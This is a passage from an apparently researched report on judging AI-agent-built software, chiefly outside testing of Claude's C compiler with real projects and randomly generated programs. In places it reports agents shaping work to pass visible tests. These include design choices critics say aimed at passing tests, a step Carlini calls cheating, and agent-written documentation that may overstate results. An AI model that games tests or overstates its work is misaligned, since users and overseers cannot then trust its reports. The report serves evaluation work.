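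Even with randomly chosen files, a tester can bias her result by stopping when she finds a failure. If a viewer handles 95% of files and she opens them one after another until one fails, there is about a 19% chance that the first failure comes within the first four files. She could then report a failure rate of at least 25%, when the true rate is 5%. Stopping after a run of successes biases the result in the viewer's favor. A tester can prevent both errors by deciding in advance how many files to test, or what rule to follow for adding more.

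Random samples can also be good at finding faults. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* mentions research in which operational testing found more bugs than directed testing. A random sample can include a kind of file that a tester looking for faults would never think to try, and the failures it finds are likely to affect many users.

### Famous targets

People trying out a new browser tend to open famous websites, but the agents may have built the browser to display those sites. Rašić says he told Claude to get pages working that included BBC, Ars Technica, Hacker News, Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and GitHub. A reviewer who opened BBC, Wikipedia and GitHub would be looking at sites the agent had worked on for weeks, even though she had chosen them without Rašić's help.

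Rašić makes this easy to deal with by publishing examples from his list. A tester can ask the maker for the full list and report separate pass rates for sites on it and sites not on it. If the browser works on nearly all of the listed sites and half of the others, half is the rate to expect for sites the agents have never worked on.

A random draw from a long list largely avoids the problem. A sample of 50 from the top 10,000 sites has only about a 3% chance of including any of the six sites that Rašić names. But public collections have a similar weakness if agents can use them during development. The PDF company could have downloaded Digital Corpora's files and had its agents fix every failure they found. A tester who suspects this can sample files that appeared on the web after the company released the version she is testing.

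## Claude's C compiler in the hands of outside testers

Anthropic published the source code of Claude's C compiler in early February 2026, along with Carlini's account of how the agents wrote it. Outsiders could build this code, unlike the first public version of Cursor's browser, and they began publishing measurements within days. One tester compiled 2,844 files of the Linux kernel without an error but got no working kernel. The same tester used the compiler to build a database that gave the right answers but took two hours to do a ten-second job. Results like these can differ without contradicting each other because they test different claims: that the compiler works at all, that it handles most C programs, or that it compares well with GCC.

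### What Carlini reported

The sixteen agents produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions. They read 2 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and wrote 140 million. Carlini says the compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", C programs meant to expose compiler faults. It builds version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for x86 (the processor family most PCs use), ARM and RISC-V. It also compiles the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg, the emulator QEMU and the game *Doom*.

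The agents had already worked on several of these targets. When they reached 99% on the test suite, each agent began trying to compile a different open-source project. Carlini's examples include SQLite and Redis. The kernel was harder to divide among the agents because it is one huge target. With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could fix a different failure, but on the kernel all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

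Carlini worked around this by using GCC as an oracle. A new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the bug's location. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files. Afterwards, they still had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

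This is a clever way to develop a compiler, but it made Linux, SQLite and Redis visible tests, like the torture tests. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that the compiler works on C programs the agents never saw. PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and QEMU might be better evidence, but Carlini doesn't say whether the agents worked on those too.

The guide that accompanies the code, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, has a longer list. It reports that PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests and that the compiler has built more than 150 other projects, which means it handles a lot of real C. However, the guide omits how many projects the agents tried without success, so readers can't calculate a pass rate. Claude also wrote the guide, except for one paragraph by a person, who writes that none of the code "has been validated for correctness" and warns that the documentation may contain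 false claims.

Carlini acknowledges that Claude's compiler can't build the whole Linux kernel for x86 by itself. An x86 computer starts up in a 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The compiler's output for this mode takes up more than 60 kilobytes, so it passes this part to GCC. Carlini says that Claude "simply cheats here". The compiler doesn't need GCC for this on ARM and RISC-V.

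Carlini's account and Anthropic's guide differ on the assembler and linker. Carlini still needed GCC's for his demo video, but according to the guide, the compiler uses its own by default, and PostgreSQL and many other projects pass their tests that way. To use GCC's assembler or linker instead, users have to select them when building the compiler. The agents may have improved the compiler's own assembler and linker after Carlini made the video, or the guide may overstate how well they work.

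### The first example in the instructions

The guide to Claude's C compiler (CCC) begins with a program that prints "Hello from CCC!". Within hours of the release, somebody reported that the program did not compile. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a programmer's test report, says that on new installations of Fedora and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, the compiler stopped because it could not find `stddef.h` and `stdarg.h`. These standard header files contain definitions that other C code relies on. The complaint received 288 thumbs-up and more than 200 comments.

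The cause was small. Claude's compiler uses GCC's copies of these two files, which normally come with a compiler rather than with the operating system. figitaki (2026) explains in *Fix #1* that the agents had written a fixed list of the folders where GCC versions 10 to 14 keep them. Fedora 43 and Ubuntu 26.04 come with GCC 15 or later, which uses a folder that wasn't on the list. figitaki proposed adding the missing folders, but other programmers replied that the list would still be wrong on ARM computers and that using a fixed list at all was a bad idea. Anthropic had not adopted the change by the start of March.

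This problem could have badly misled a tester with the wrong version of Linux. Nearly every C program uses the standard headers, so the compiler's pass rate on real projects would have been close to zero on Fedora 43, though it might have built most of them on a computer with GCC 14. Harshanu had GCC 14.2 and compiled large programs without running into the problem.

The failure is evidence that the compiler was not ready for other people to use, since one trial on a current version of Fedora would have exposed it. It also weakens the claim that the compiler needs no outside tools, because the compiler could work without running GCC only if some of GCC's files were on the computer.

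### 2,844 files and no kernel

Harshanu then tried to build Linux 6.9 for x86 in its standard configuration. GCC handled the 16-bit start-up code and the assembly files, and Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files with no errors and 96 warnings. But when the linker tried to combine the compiled files into a single program, it reported about 40,784 references to symbols it could not find, and the build stopped without producing a kernel.

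Harshanu found only two patterns among the errors, so two faults may have produced all the errors. One pattern involved a table that the kernel uses to switch optional code on and off, and the other involved a list of kernel functions that add-on modules can call.

The absence of compiler errors, on the other hand, is less impressive than it sounds. In *Claude's C Compiler vs. GCC*, a Hacker News discussion that unchar1 started about Harshanu's results, a user called josephcsible pointed out that the compiler could have turned much of the kernel into garbage without reporting an error. Claude's compiler is also unusually reluctant to complain:

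- *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* describes six deliberately broken programs. GCC objected to all six and Claude's compiler to two. It silently accepted a function call with too many arguments and a variable defined twice with different values.
- Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, by a veteran compiler writer, reports that it allows arithmetic on whole data structures, which makes no sense in C.
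- The guide says that the compiler ignores most options it doesn't recognise, so that it can stand in for GCC in existing projects.

Compiling the 2,844 files without an error shows mainly that Claude's compiler could read them, not that it translated them correctly. A program that accepted any input would also have reported no errors. Claude's compiler is far better than that, because it has to understand GCC's dialect of C to translate the kernel into anything that runs.

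#### Two set-ups

Carlini says the compiler builds a kernel that boots, but Harshanu could not build one. Both reports could be accurate, because Carlini and Harshanu probably used different assemblers. If Carlini built his x86 kernel the way he made his demo, GCC's assembler turned the compiler's output into machine code. Harshanu selected GCC only for the 16-bit code, so the agents' own assembler handled the rest. Both may have used the same kind of linker, since the kernel's build scripts normally call the system's linker directly.

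That makes the agents' assembler the most likely cause. Both faulty tables come from fragments of assembly language inside the kernel's C code, and an assembler that mishandled those fragments could easily cause thousands of errors of the same two kinds. Harshanu attributes the incorrect entries to the compiler in general, without distinguishing it from its assembler.

Carlini may also have built a smaller kernel, which might avoid the faulty tables, but he doesn't give the configuration he used. He may have used a different version of the compiler too, because Claude was still changing it after the release. DSMan195276, another user in the discussion that unchar1 started, noticed that the published code documented a successful Linux boot only for RISC-V, although Carlini mentions all three processor families.

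A tester could check the main suspicion by rebuilding the kernel with GCC's assembler and changing nothing else. This would take an afternoon at most, since compiling the C files took Harshanu about 43 minutes, but nobody appears to have published the result. For now, the only evidence for the bootable x86 kernel is Carlini's account and his demo. The kernel is probably real, because he had little reason to invent it and freely listed less flattering facts. Harshanu's result shows only that the compiler's own assembler was not good enough to build a standard x86 kernel, even though the agents had spent much of their time on Linux.

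HarHarVeryFunny, a commenter in a discussion of the announcement on Brian Lovin's website, suggests why the assembler lagged behind. An assembler is normally easier to write than a compiler, but the agents had the torture tests for the compiler and perhaps nothing comparable for the assembler. This is a guess, though it fits how agents behaved in the experiments with visible tests.

### SQLite and the two-hour benchmark

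SQLite suits this kind of test because its makers distribute it as one large file of fairly standard C. Harshanu compiled it with both compilers and ran the same 42 database operations on each version, using one table of 100,000 rows and another of 10,000. The GCC version took 10.3 seconds without optimisation and 6.1 seconds with it. The version from Claude's compiler took 2 hours and 6 minutes, or 737 times as long as the unoptimised GCC version.

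Harshanu says both versions gave the same answers, and the slow one also passed five further checks, including tests with a very large data item and with unusual characters. But teraflop, a Hacker News user who read the test script, reported that it didn't seem to check anything except whether the program crashed. According to the guide, SQLite passes its own test suite when built with Claude's compiler, but Harshanu did not run that suite.

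The slowdown varied enormously between operations:

| Operation | Unoptimised GCC | Claude's compiler | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 times |
| Group rows and sort the groups | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9 times |
| Find rows whose value is in the second table | 0.020 s | 15.5 s | 777 times |
| Join the two tables and group the result | 0.002 s | 52.5 s | 26,235 times |
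| Find rows whose value is not in the second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 times |

The last operation accounts for about 98% of the two hours. The other 41 together took roughly ten times as long as with GCC, so the figure of 737 mostly reflects that one query rather than SQLite as a whole. An application that only stored and retrieved simple records might run at half its usual speed, but one that relied on the last kind of query would be unusable.

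#### Why the explanation falls short

Harshanu attributes the slowdown mainly to poor use of registers, the few very fast storage places inside a processor. A good compiler keeps the values a program is using in registers, but Claude's compiler keeps copying them out to memory and back. In a small test program with 32 variables, this made the code 4.2 times as slow as unoptimised GCC's, and SQLite's central function has more than 100 variables. Harshanu adds another factor of two or three because the compiled SQLite is nearly three times as large, too large for the processor's fastest memory. He says the slow query goes through about a billion steps, over which these factors combine into a 158,000-fold slowdown.

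The arithmetic doesn't work, as teraflop pointed out. Factors of 4 and 3 multiply to 12, and a billion steps take 12 times as long if each one does. That leaves a further factor of about 13,000 unexplained.

The figure of a billion steps is doubtful too. Harshanu gets it by assuming that SQLite compares each of the 100,000 rows with all 10,000 rows of the second table. GCC's version finished in 0.047 seconds, which would require 21 billion comparisons a second, several times the clock rate of an ordinary processor. SQLite must have made fewer comparisons, presumably by preparing the second table once so that it could look up each value quickly.

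teraflop suspects a miscompilation, meaning that Claude's compiler changed what SQLite does as well as how fast it does it. The numbers are at least consistent with this. Spread over 100,000 rows, 7,432 seconds comes to 74 milliseconds per row, and GCC's version needed only 47 milliseconds for the entire query. A version of SQLite that mistakenly prepared the second table again for every row would be about as slow as the one Harshanu tested. That is only a guess from the timings, and other faults could produce the same total.

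Later work on the compiler makes it look even less likely that registers are the whole explanation. A programmer called levkropp published LCCC, a modified copy that uses a new method to assign values to registers. LCCC's *Roadmap* credits that change with a gain of 20% to 25% on code that needs many registers. The method could probably be improved further, but a gain of this size is far too small to explain a factor of thousands.

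Nobody seems to have traced the slow query to a particular fault. Harshanu tried to inspect the running program with a debugger, but the compiler had left out the function names, and the record of which function had called which was corrupted. Someone with the two versions of SQLite could still count how often each one prepares the second table.

If the compiler only produces slow code, users can decide whether to accept it. But if it makes SQLite run the wrong steps and still reach the right answer, the same fault could produce a wrong answer in another program. Tests that compare only the final output would miss the fault in SQLite, but researchers who use randomly generated programs to look for miscompilations might catch it.

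### Speed on other programs

SPEC CPU2017 is a standard set of real programs for comparing processors. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* reports results for the eight of them written purely in C. The measurements are real, although the article is written as a parody of revolutionary slogans and some readers took it for an April Fools' joke. On three recent processors, from Arm, AMD and Intel, the programs built with Claude's compiler lost on average more than 70% of the performance they had when built with GCC. A 70% loss means a program takes about 3.3 times as long to run. The smallest loss, in a program called 505.mcf, was less than 35%.

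When Claude's C compiler built SPEC's Perl benchmark, one of Intel's newest processors scored only 0.76. SPEC scores are relative to a historical Sun server, which counts as 1, so the new processor was slower than the old server.

One of the eight programs, an edition of GCC itself, crashed every time on the Arm processor but completed some runs on the other two processors. Chips and Cheese did not look for the cause. The compiler may be at fault, but old C programs sometimes break the language's rules in ways that only show up when the compiler changes.

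These programs are less likely than a single slow query to have been chosen to make the compiler look bad. An outside organisation selected them years before Claude's compiler existed, and Chips and Cheese ran every one written purely in C. Eight programs are still too few to estimate how often the compiler's output crashes.

Carlini's statement that even unoptimised GCC produces more efficient code than Claude's compiler is usually right, but not always. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran timed a simulator of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, over 47 million steps. The version from Claude's compiler took 0.38 seconds, compared with 0.42 for unoptimised GCC and 0.14 for optimised GCC. The output was correct in all four test cases. Testers have found Claude's compiler anywhere from slightly faster than unoptimised GCC to hundreds of times slower, depending on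 the program, so any quoted figure should be accompanied by the program's name.

Users can't make compiled programs faster by asking for more optimisation. Claude's compiler accepts GCC's options for different optimisation levels, but according to Anthropic's guide, all levels do the same thing. Harshanu confirmed this for SQLite, where the lowest level and a higher one produced identical files. Shape of Code found that the source includes code for one well-known optimisation, which calculates a repeated expression only once, but the compiler didn't perform it in a few small tests. Carlini had put one agent in charge of producing efficient code. A test that checks only whether a program prints the right answer passes whether or not an optimisation works, so the agents would have needed to test speed or the machine code itself to notice the problem.

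### What compiler experts found in the code

Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, read the source and its history. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, calls it "a competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. He also thinks that several design choices were aimed at passing tests, so the compiler will not do well far beyond its test suite. The fixed list of header folders fits that description because it worked on the computers where the agents ran their tests but failed on newer ones.

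His other evidence is the list of user-reported bugs, which is a poor guide to how often the compiler fails. Outsiders who tried new, valid C programs mostly had good results. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* covers about a dozen C features, including functions with a variable number of arguments and special floating-point values such as infinity, and the output matched GCC's in nearly every case. The one crash, at ten million levels of recursion, also happened with unoptimised GCC. Shape of Code reports trying examples of rare features from its author's book on the C standard, and the compiler handled complex numbers and odd rules about names.

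Lattner's prediction looks right for invalid programs, new versions of Linux and speed, but too pessimistic for ordinary C code. However, these testers wrote or chose their own examples, most of them tiny. Nobody appears to have published a test of the compiler on a random sample of real C projects.

The two experts also disagree about how original the code is. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but Claude had been trained on a great deal of code. Lattner believes it "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, which he considers legitimate, since he learned from GCC himself. Shape of Code's author suspected the same at first, but searched for some of the source's comments and found no matches elsewhere. That search would miss translated code with new comments, so it doesn't settle the question. Either way, C compilers are a familiar kind of program, so success with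 one is weaker evidence that agents could write an equally large program of an unfamiliar kind.

### Modified versions and successors

LCCC, the main later version of the compiler, comes from levkropp, not Anthropic. Its page gives results for six small benchmarks. In four, its code takes 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as optimised GCC's, and in a fifth the two are about equal. In the sixth, which calculates a Fibonacci number, LCCC's code is 478 times faster. The standard textbook function for this calls itself twice at every step, and LCCC has a special optimisation that replaces such functions with a loop. Few real programs calculate Fibonacci numbers that way, so this result is the least useful of the six for predicting how LCCC will do on other software. The other five suggest that much of the original's slowness was fixable, at least in small programs. The header problem remains, though,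 and under LCCC's *Getting Started* instructions, users still type in the location of GCC's header files by hand.

Another modified copy of the compiler, from an account called blitzy, gained support for linker scripts in March. These scripts tell a linker how to arrange a program in memory, and the Linux kernel depends on a long one. The note on that change, below figitaki's proposed fix, lists 64 integration tests as passed and one as failed, but doesn't mention building Linux.

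Other people have since had agents write C compilers with less effort. In Massively Parallel Procrastination's *I vibe-coded a C compiler that can build SQLite*, a programmer describes typing the task into a phone one night before bed. The compiler is for Macs with ARM processors, and the programmer says it is much less ambitious than Anthropic's. Claude's compiler could also build SQLite, so a tester might start by timing the query that took Harshanu two hours.

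Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, but neither Carlini nor the company appears to have published a compiler written by any of them.

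## Testing the same compiler on randomly generated programs

The outside testers had to find or write every program they gave Claude's C compiler, and few tried more than a dozen. A program generator can write 200,000 new ones overnight, and the agents that built the compiler cannot have tested it on them. In March, Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose research group created the well-known generators Csmith and YARPGen, reported that the compiler at first got many of their programs wrong. After another AI agent repaired 11 faults, neither generator produced a program that the compiler got wrong.

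### How a generated test works

Each test has up to four steps:

1. The generator writes a random but valid C program.
2. The tester compiles it with the compiler she is testing and runs the result.
3. She compares the output with the right answer, which comes from a second compiler or from the generator itself.
4. If the two differ, she uses another tool to shrink the program to a few lines that still show the fault.

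*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes how Csmith generates a program. Csmith creates some data structures, then builds functions piece by piece. At each point it picks at random from the constructs C allows there, such as a loop, an assignment or a call to another function, and discards any piece that breaks its safety rules. The finished program takes no input, carries out a long series of calculations and prints a checksum of the final values of its global variables. If the compiler gets even one of those values wrong, the checksum will almost certainly change.

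Csmith can't predict the checksum, so testers use differential testing: they compile the same program with the compiler under test and with another, such as GCC, and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a third compiler can usually show which. This method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, but Yang, Chen and colleagues had never seen even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. YARPGen tracks the value of every variable as it generates a program, so it can compute the correct output without a second compiler.

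About 10% of the programs Csmith generates apparently never finish. Testers stop these programs after a time limit and don't count them as failures if the versions built with the trusted compiler also exceed the limit.

C suits this method unusually well because, on a given type of computer, the rules of the language determine exactly what such a program should output. By contrast, good PDF viewers sometimes display the same file differently.

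### Keeping out undefined behaviour

The C standard gives no meaning to certain operations, such as dividing by zero or reading a variable before assigning it a value. Programmers call this *undefined behaviour*. A compiler may assume it never happens, and a program in which it does happen may do anything.

*CSMITHEDGE*, by Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, gives the example of a function that squares a 32-bit whole number and prints "Overflow!" if the result is negative. The square of 1,000,000 is too large for 32 bits, and C leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. When GCC 7.5 compiled the function without optimisation, the result was negative and the program printed the message. With optimisation, GCC removed the check because a square that doesn't overflow is never negative, so the program printed nothing. C allows both outputs, so a tester who compared them would wrongly report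 a compiler fault.

The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and a large program generated without precautions would almost always contain some. Csmith therefore surrounds risky arithmetic with checks. For instance, its division returns the first number if the second is zero. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a generator designed to avoid these checks, because they can hide the patterns that a compiler tries to optimise. YARPGen tracks every value, so when an addition would overflow, it can write a subtraction instead.

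### Shrinking a failing program

Csmith exposed the most crashes with programs of about 81 kilobytes, which are too long to see at a glance what went wrong. A shrinking tool deletes or simplifies one piece of the program, then compiles the shorter version with both compilers and runs the results. If the outputs still differ, it keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, started with 98 failing programs of 37 to 297 kilobytes and usually reduced each to less than half a kilobyte.

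Shrinking a program can reintroduce undefined behaviour. Suppose a program sets x to 2 and returns x + 1, but a faulty compiler makes it return something other than 3. If the tool deletes the line that sets x, the program reads a variable with no value. Two compilers can then legitimately give different results, so the tool keeps the deletion and continues shrinking a program that no longer shows a fault. *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* warns that this will almost certainly happen unless other tools check each shorter version for undefined behaviour. Compiler developers see many reports of this kind. Regehr, Chen and colleagues quote the maker of one commercial C compiler as saying that fewer than 1% of the bug reports it receives describe real bugs.

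Deleting parts of a program also changes its correct output, so YARPGen's prediction no longer applies. Testers need a second compiler when they shrink a program, even if they found the failure without one.

### Fourteen failures in 101 programs

Before Regehr began, someone had already tried both generators and posted the results on the compiler's GitHub page. The compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs (95% confidence interval about 8% to 22%) and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs (about 2% to 11%). Sampling is easy here because the target population is every program the generator could write, and each run draws a new one at random.

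The same compiler passes 99% of GCC's torture tests but fails on 14% of Csmith programs. Part of the difference is that the agents could work on the torture tests until they passed, whereas the Csmith failure rate suggests they never used Csmith. Csmith programs are also harder, because each one combines many operations and the compiler fails if it gets any of them wrong.

Yang, Chen and colleagues ran a million programs generated by Csmith through 21 versions of GCC and LLVM. GCC 3.0 miscompiled about 0.04% of them. Claude's compiler failed more than 300 times as often, although the programs in the two tests may have differed in size and content. GCC 3.0 is a fairer comparison than today's GCC because it came out in 2001, years before Csmith existed, so its developers could not have used Csmith to find its faults. Today's GCC has had years of fixes for bugs that random program generators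 found, and RISE, an industry project for software on RISC-V processors, continuously runs Csmith and YARPGen against it.

A few faults can cause a high failure rate. LLVM 2.4 miscompiled 7.5% of the programs, but the next version miscompiled only 0.18%, so one or two common faults probably caused most of the failures. In a comment on *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), the engineer Song Li recalls generating 10,000 tests for a chip-design program. About 1,000 failed on the first day, and around 20 bugs caused those failures.

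### A division that came out wrong

Regehr ran YARPGen and the compiler in a loop and shrank each program that failed. He shows one of the shrunken programs, which is ten lines long and has `b = a / (long)3` as its main line.

The variable `a` holds 3,357,492,005. It is an unsigned 32-bit number, so it can't be negative and can go up to 4,294,967,295. The 3 is a `long`, a 64-bit number that can be negative. Because the two types differ, C converts `a` to a `long` with the same value before dividing. Dropping the fraction from the result gives 1,119,164,001, which fits into `b`, a 32-bit number that can be negative and goes up to 2,147,483,647. The rest of the program, left over from the original checksum, combines `b` with zero, which doesn't change it, and prints it. The correct output is therefore 1119164001, but the program built with Claude's compiler printed something else.

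A compiler could get this division wrong by treating an unsigned number as one that can be negative. The 32 bits that stand for 3,357,492,005 would then stand for −937,475,291, and dividing that by 3 would put −312,491,763 into `b`. Regehr doesn't give the wrong output or say which fault caused it, but one of the later repairs fits well. The compiler had assumed that many unsigned 32-bit values were at most 2,147,483,647, and had used a faster method of division that is valid only within that limit. If that was the cause, the same line would work whenever `a` was within the limit, so an everyday program could run for years without a wrong answer.

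### Eleven repairs and two quiet nights

Regehr does not program in Rust, which Claude's compiler is written in, so he gave each shrunken program to OpenAI's Codex and asked it to fix the bug and add a test. Codex could compare the compiler's results with those of GCC and LLVM, but he gave it no other guidance. Once, an incorrectly shrunken program contained undefined behaviour, and Codex went badly wrong trying to fix a bug that didn't exist. Regehr noticed and discarded the work.

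Nearly all of the 11 faults involve whole numbers of different sizes or signs. In one, the compiler could treat −8 as negative in a calculation where C requires converting it to the unsigned number 4,294,967,288.

After the eleventh repair, Regehr ran YARPGen overnight. It generated around 200,000 programs, and the compiler miscompiled none of them. He then ran Csmith overnight and found no miscompilations in about 200,000 more programs. At the original rate of 14%, about 28,000 of the Csmith programs would have failed.

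The Csmith result is the stronger evidence of the two because all 11 repairs came from YARPGen failures, so the Csmith programs served as hidden tests. If Codex had fixed only the cases it saw, Csmith would probably have exposed that within minutes. Regehr had half expected clumsy patches and was impressed, though he says he doesn't know whether the repairs are good beyond seeming to work. He doesn't report rerunning the torture tests or rebuilding Linux. Those checks would have been worth doing, since Carlini found that fixes to this compiler frequently broke other things.

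Agents can also use generated programs as visible tests. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* describes another C compiler, which agents wrote for about $44 in model charges, using Csmith as one of their checks. Of 100 Csmith programs, 61 passed at first, 29 did not compile, six were miscompiled and four timed out. After repairs, 93 passed, and the other seven also timed out with an established compiler. The researchers sensibly reused the same 100 programs to show that repairs survived later changes. To estimate how often the compiler fails, they would have needed 100 new programs, which Csmith can generate quickly.

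### What the quiet nights cover

By the rule of three, 200,000 programs without a failure put the failure rate below about 1.5 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. This limit is slightly too favourable for YARPGen, because Regehr kept repairing and retesting the compiler until a night passed without a failure, which he didn't have to do with Csmith.

The tests could still have missed rare faults. Livinskii and colleagues observe that a few faults tend to cause most failures, while others are extremely rare. One fault might affect 1% of generated programs, another 0.01% and another 0.0001%, or one in a million. A fault that rare has an 82% chance of not appearing in 200,000 programs.

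More importantly, the limit applies only to the kinds of programs these generators write. In 2011, Csmith's programs contained no text strings, fractional numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Regehr used the first version of YARPGen, whose programs contain no function calls between calculations and hardly any loops. SQLite and the Linux kernel make heavy use of such features. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr report in *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* that a later version of YARPGen, which concentrates on loops, has found 122 bugs in GCC, Clang and other compilers. That version would be an obvious one to try next.

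Both generators also produce only valid programs and check only what those programs print. They can't reveal that Claude's compiler accepts many invalid programs or that the code it produces runs slowly, so the query that took SQLite two hours remains unexplained. Anyone with the repaired compiler could rebuild SQLite and time the query to check whether one of the 11 faults caused the slowdown.

Other compilers have passed long runs of random tests and still had bugs. Even-Mendoza and colleagues quote a 2019 message in which Regehr reported running a million Csmith programs through LLVM without a crash or miscompilation. They call such compilers "immune" to a generator, because the remaining bugs are in parts of the compiler that the generator's programs rarely or never reach. Their own tool relaxes some of Csmith's safety rules to produce more varied programs, and checks for undefined behaviour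 when two compilers disagree. It found seven new miscompilation bugs in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that intensive testing with ordinary Csmith had missed.

### Regehr's verdict

Regehr concludes that the compiler needed only a modest number of repairs to seem correct on the part of C that the two generators use. He stresses that the agents might instead have produced a compiler "irrevocably specialized for its initial testing environment", with a design that could never handle C in general. Lattner had predicted that the compiler would not do well far beyond its test suite. The 14% failure rate supports that prediction for the version Anthropic published, but the success of 11 repairs suggests that the basic design was sound.

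Regehr also says that many programmers could not write such a capable compiler in six months. He quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on a program that only reads and interprets C code, and was still fixing bugs in it a year later.

But Regehr also describes the 11 faults as mostly the kind that programmers make when they haven't read the C standard carefully, and says a serious compiler would not have them. The compiler surely has more faults in the parts of C that the generators leave out. He writes that the compiler "isn't even a useful prototype" for people who work on production compilers. He also points out that Codex's training data included many C compilers, which makes its repairs somewhat less surprising.

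He contrasts these faults with those in production compilers, most of which are in the *optimiser*, the part that rewrites code to make it faster. But by Codex's descriptions, seven of these 11 faults were also in steps meant to simplify code or speed it up. They differ from the faults in production compilers more in how elementary they are than in where they occur.

Skilled people have put elementary faults into serious compilers too. Regehr doesn't think his group ever found one like these in GCC, but the group's 2011 paper opens with a related bug in a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux. That version mixed up signed and unsigned numbers, so the code it produced treated 1 as greater than 255. It was heavily modified, and the original GCC did not have the bug. CompCert, a compiler whose developers have mathematically proved much of it correct, had six faults of this sort in a part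 that the proof did not cover at the time. Even so, 11 such faults in one finished compiler would be unusual.

### Whether such faults matter to users

Critics of generated tests doubt that a fault matters if it shows up only in a program no person would write. Developers have limited time, and ordinary use will probably reveal the faults that affect real code. The Shape of Code's *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests?* (2020) explains that generated code is very different from human code, so it often runs parts of a compiler that human code seldom reaches. Generated code is therefore good at finding mistakes but a poor guide to how often users will meet them.

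Some compiler bugs found with randomly generated programs also affect real users. Yang, Chen and colleagues describe eight cases in which a programmer reported a miscompilation that Csmith had already found, and the compiler's developers marked the new report as a duplicate. GCC's developers also gave 25 of the Csmith bugs their highest priority, which is reserved for bugs serious enough to hold up a release. Livinskii and colleagues say that other people independently reported about 10% of the LLVM bugs YARPGen had found. These figures don't show how many of the bugs found this way have no practical effect.

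In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) measured how 45 fixed LLVM bugs affected 309 Debian packages. Generators and similar tools had found 27 of the bugs, users had reported ten, and eight had come from attempts to prove parts of LLVM correct. The researchers built the packages with LLVM from just before and just after each fix and compared the results. Of the 27 bugs found by generators and similar tools, 12 changed the compiled code of at least one package, compared with two of the ten that users had reported. The changes usually affected a tiny share of a package's functions. In the packages' own tests, one tool-found bug and one user-reported bug each caused a single failure.

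Bugs from generated programs therefore mattered at least as much as bugs from real programs, though neither kind mattered much. The packages' tests may have missed some wrong results, because they typically ran only about half of the code in the 39 packages where the researchers could measure this. The researchers repeated the experiment on SQLite, whose tests run more than 98% of its code, and found one more failure, in which the remainder of 232 divided by 78 came out as 254 instead of 76. The faulty line was in the test program, not in SQLite.

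The 11 faults in Claude's compiler may do more harm than those found in a mature compiler like LLVM. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that users of such a compiler have already run into the faults that affect common code, so only the rare ones remain, and they warn that results might differ for less mature compilers. Few people had used Claude's compiler, and its faults affected up to one in seven generated programs. But according to Anthropic's guide, PostgreSQL passes all its tests when built with Claude's compiler, so ordinary programs must trigger the faults much less often than Csmith's do.

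Nobody appears to have measured how much less often, although the versions before and after the repairs are both public. A tester could build a few hundred Debian packages with each version, as Marcozzi and colleagues did with LLVM, and count how many behave differently.

Even a fault that ordinary code never triggers can be dangerous if an attacker knows about it. Marcozzi and colleagues mention researchers who used an LLVM bug, found with a program generator, to hide a backdoor in a program. The source code looked harmless, but the miscompiled program let an attacker in.

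### Choosing between generated and real programs

Real programs are the better test of whether the compiler will build a particular user's software, because the failure rate on Csmith's output doesn't predict that. Generated programs are better for checking whether the compiler follows the rules of C on code its builders didn't use during development. The supply is unlimited, each program has one correct result, and a failing program can usually be reduced to a small example that a programmer or an agent can use to fix the bug.

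Some tools combine the two by starting from existing code. One family runs a real program on a fixed input, records which lines did not run, and deletes some of them at random. The output for that input should stay the same, so any change points to a miscompilation. Marcozzi and colleagues credit this method with finding more than 1,600 bugs in GCC and LLVM. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) describes a tool that drew 587 ways of altering a program from 1,760 past bug reports, so that new tests resemble code that has triggered bugs before.

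Agents have also made it much easier to build a generator for a compiler that lacks one. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, a programmer had Codex and Claude test ptxas, Nvidia's production compiler for the low-level code of its graphics chips. Within three days they had found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later they had about 80, though some probably share a cause. Many could be reduced to fairly ordinary-looking instructions.

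## Testing many projects at once: ProgramBench, MirrorCode and SWE-Recreation

Regehr's two generators produced about 400,000 test programs in two nights, but they all tested the same compiler. A customer who wants agents to write her a spreadsheet or a booking website learns little from that, because agents may be unusually good at writing compilers. She needs results from many different projects.

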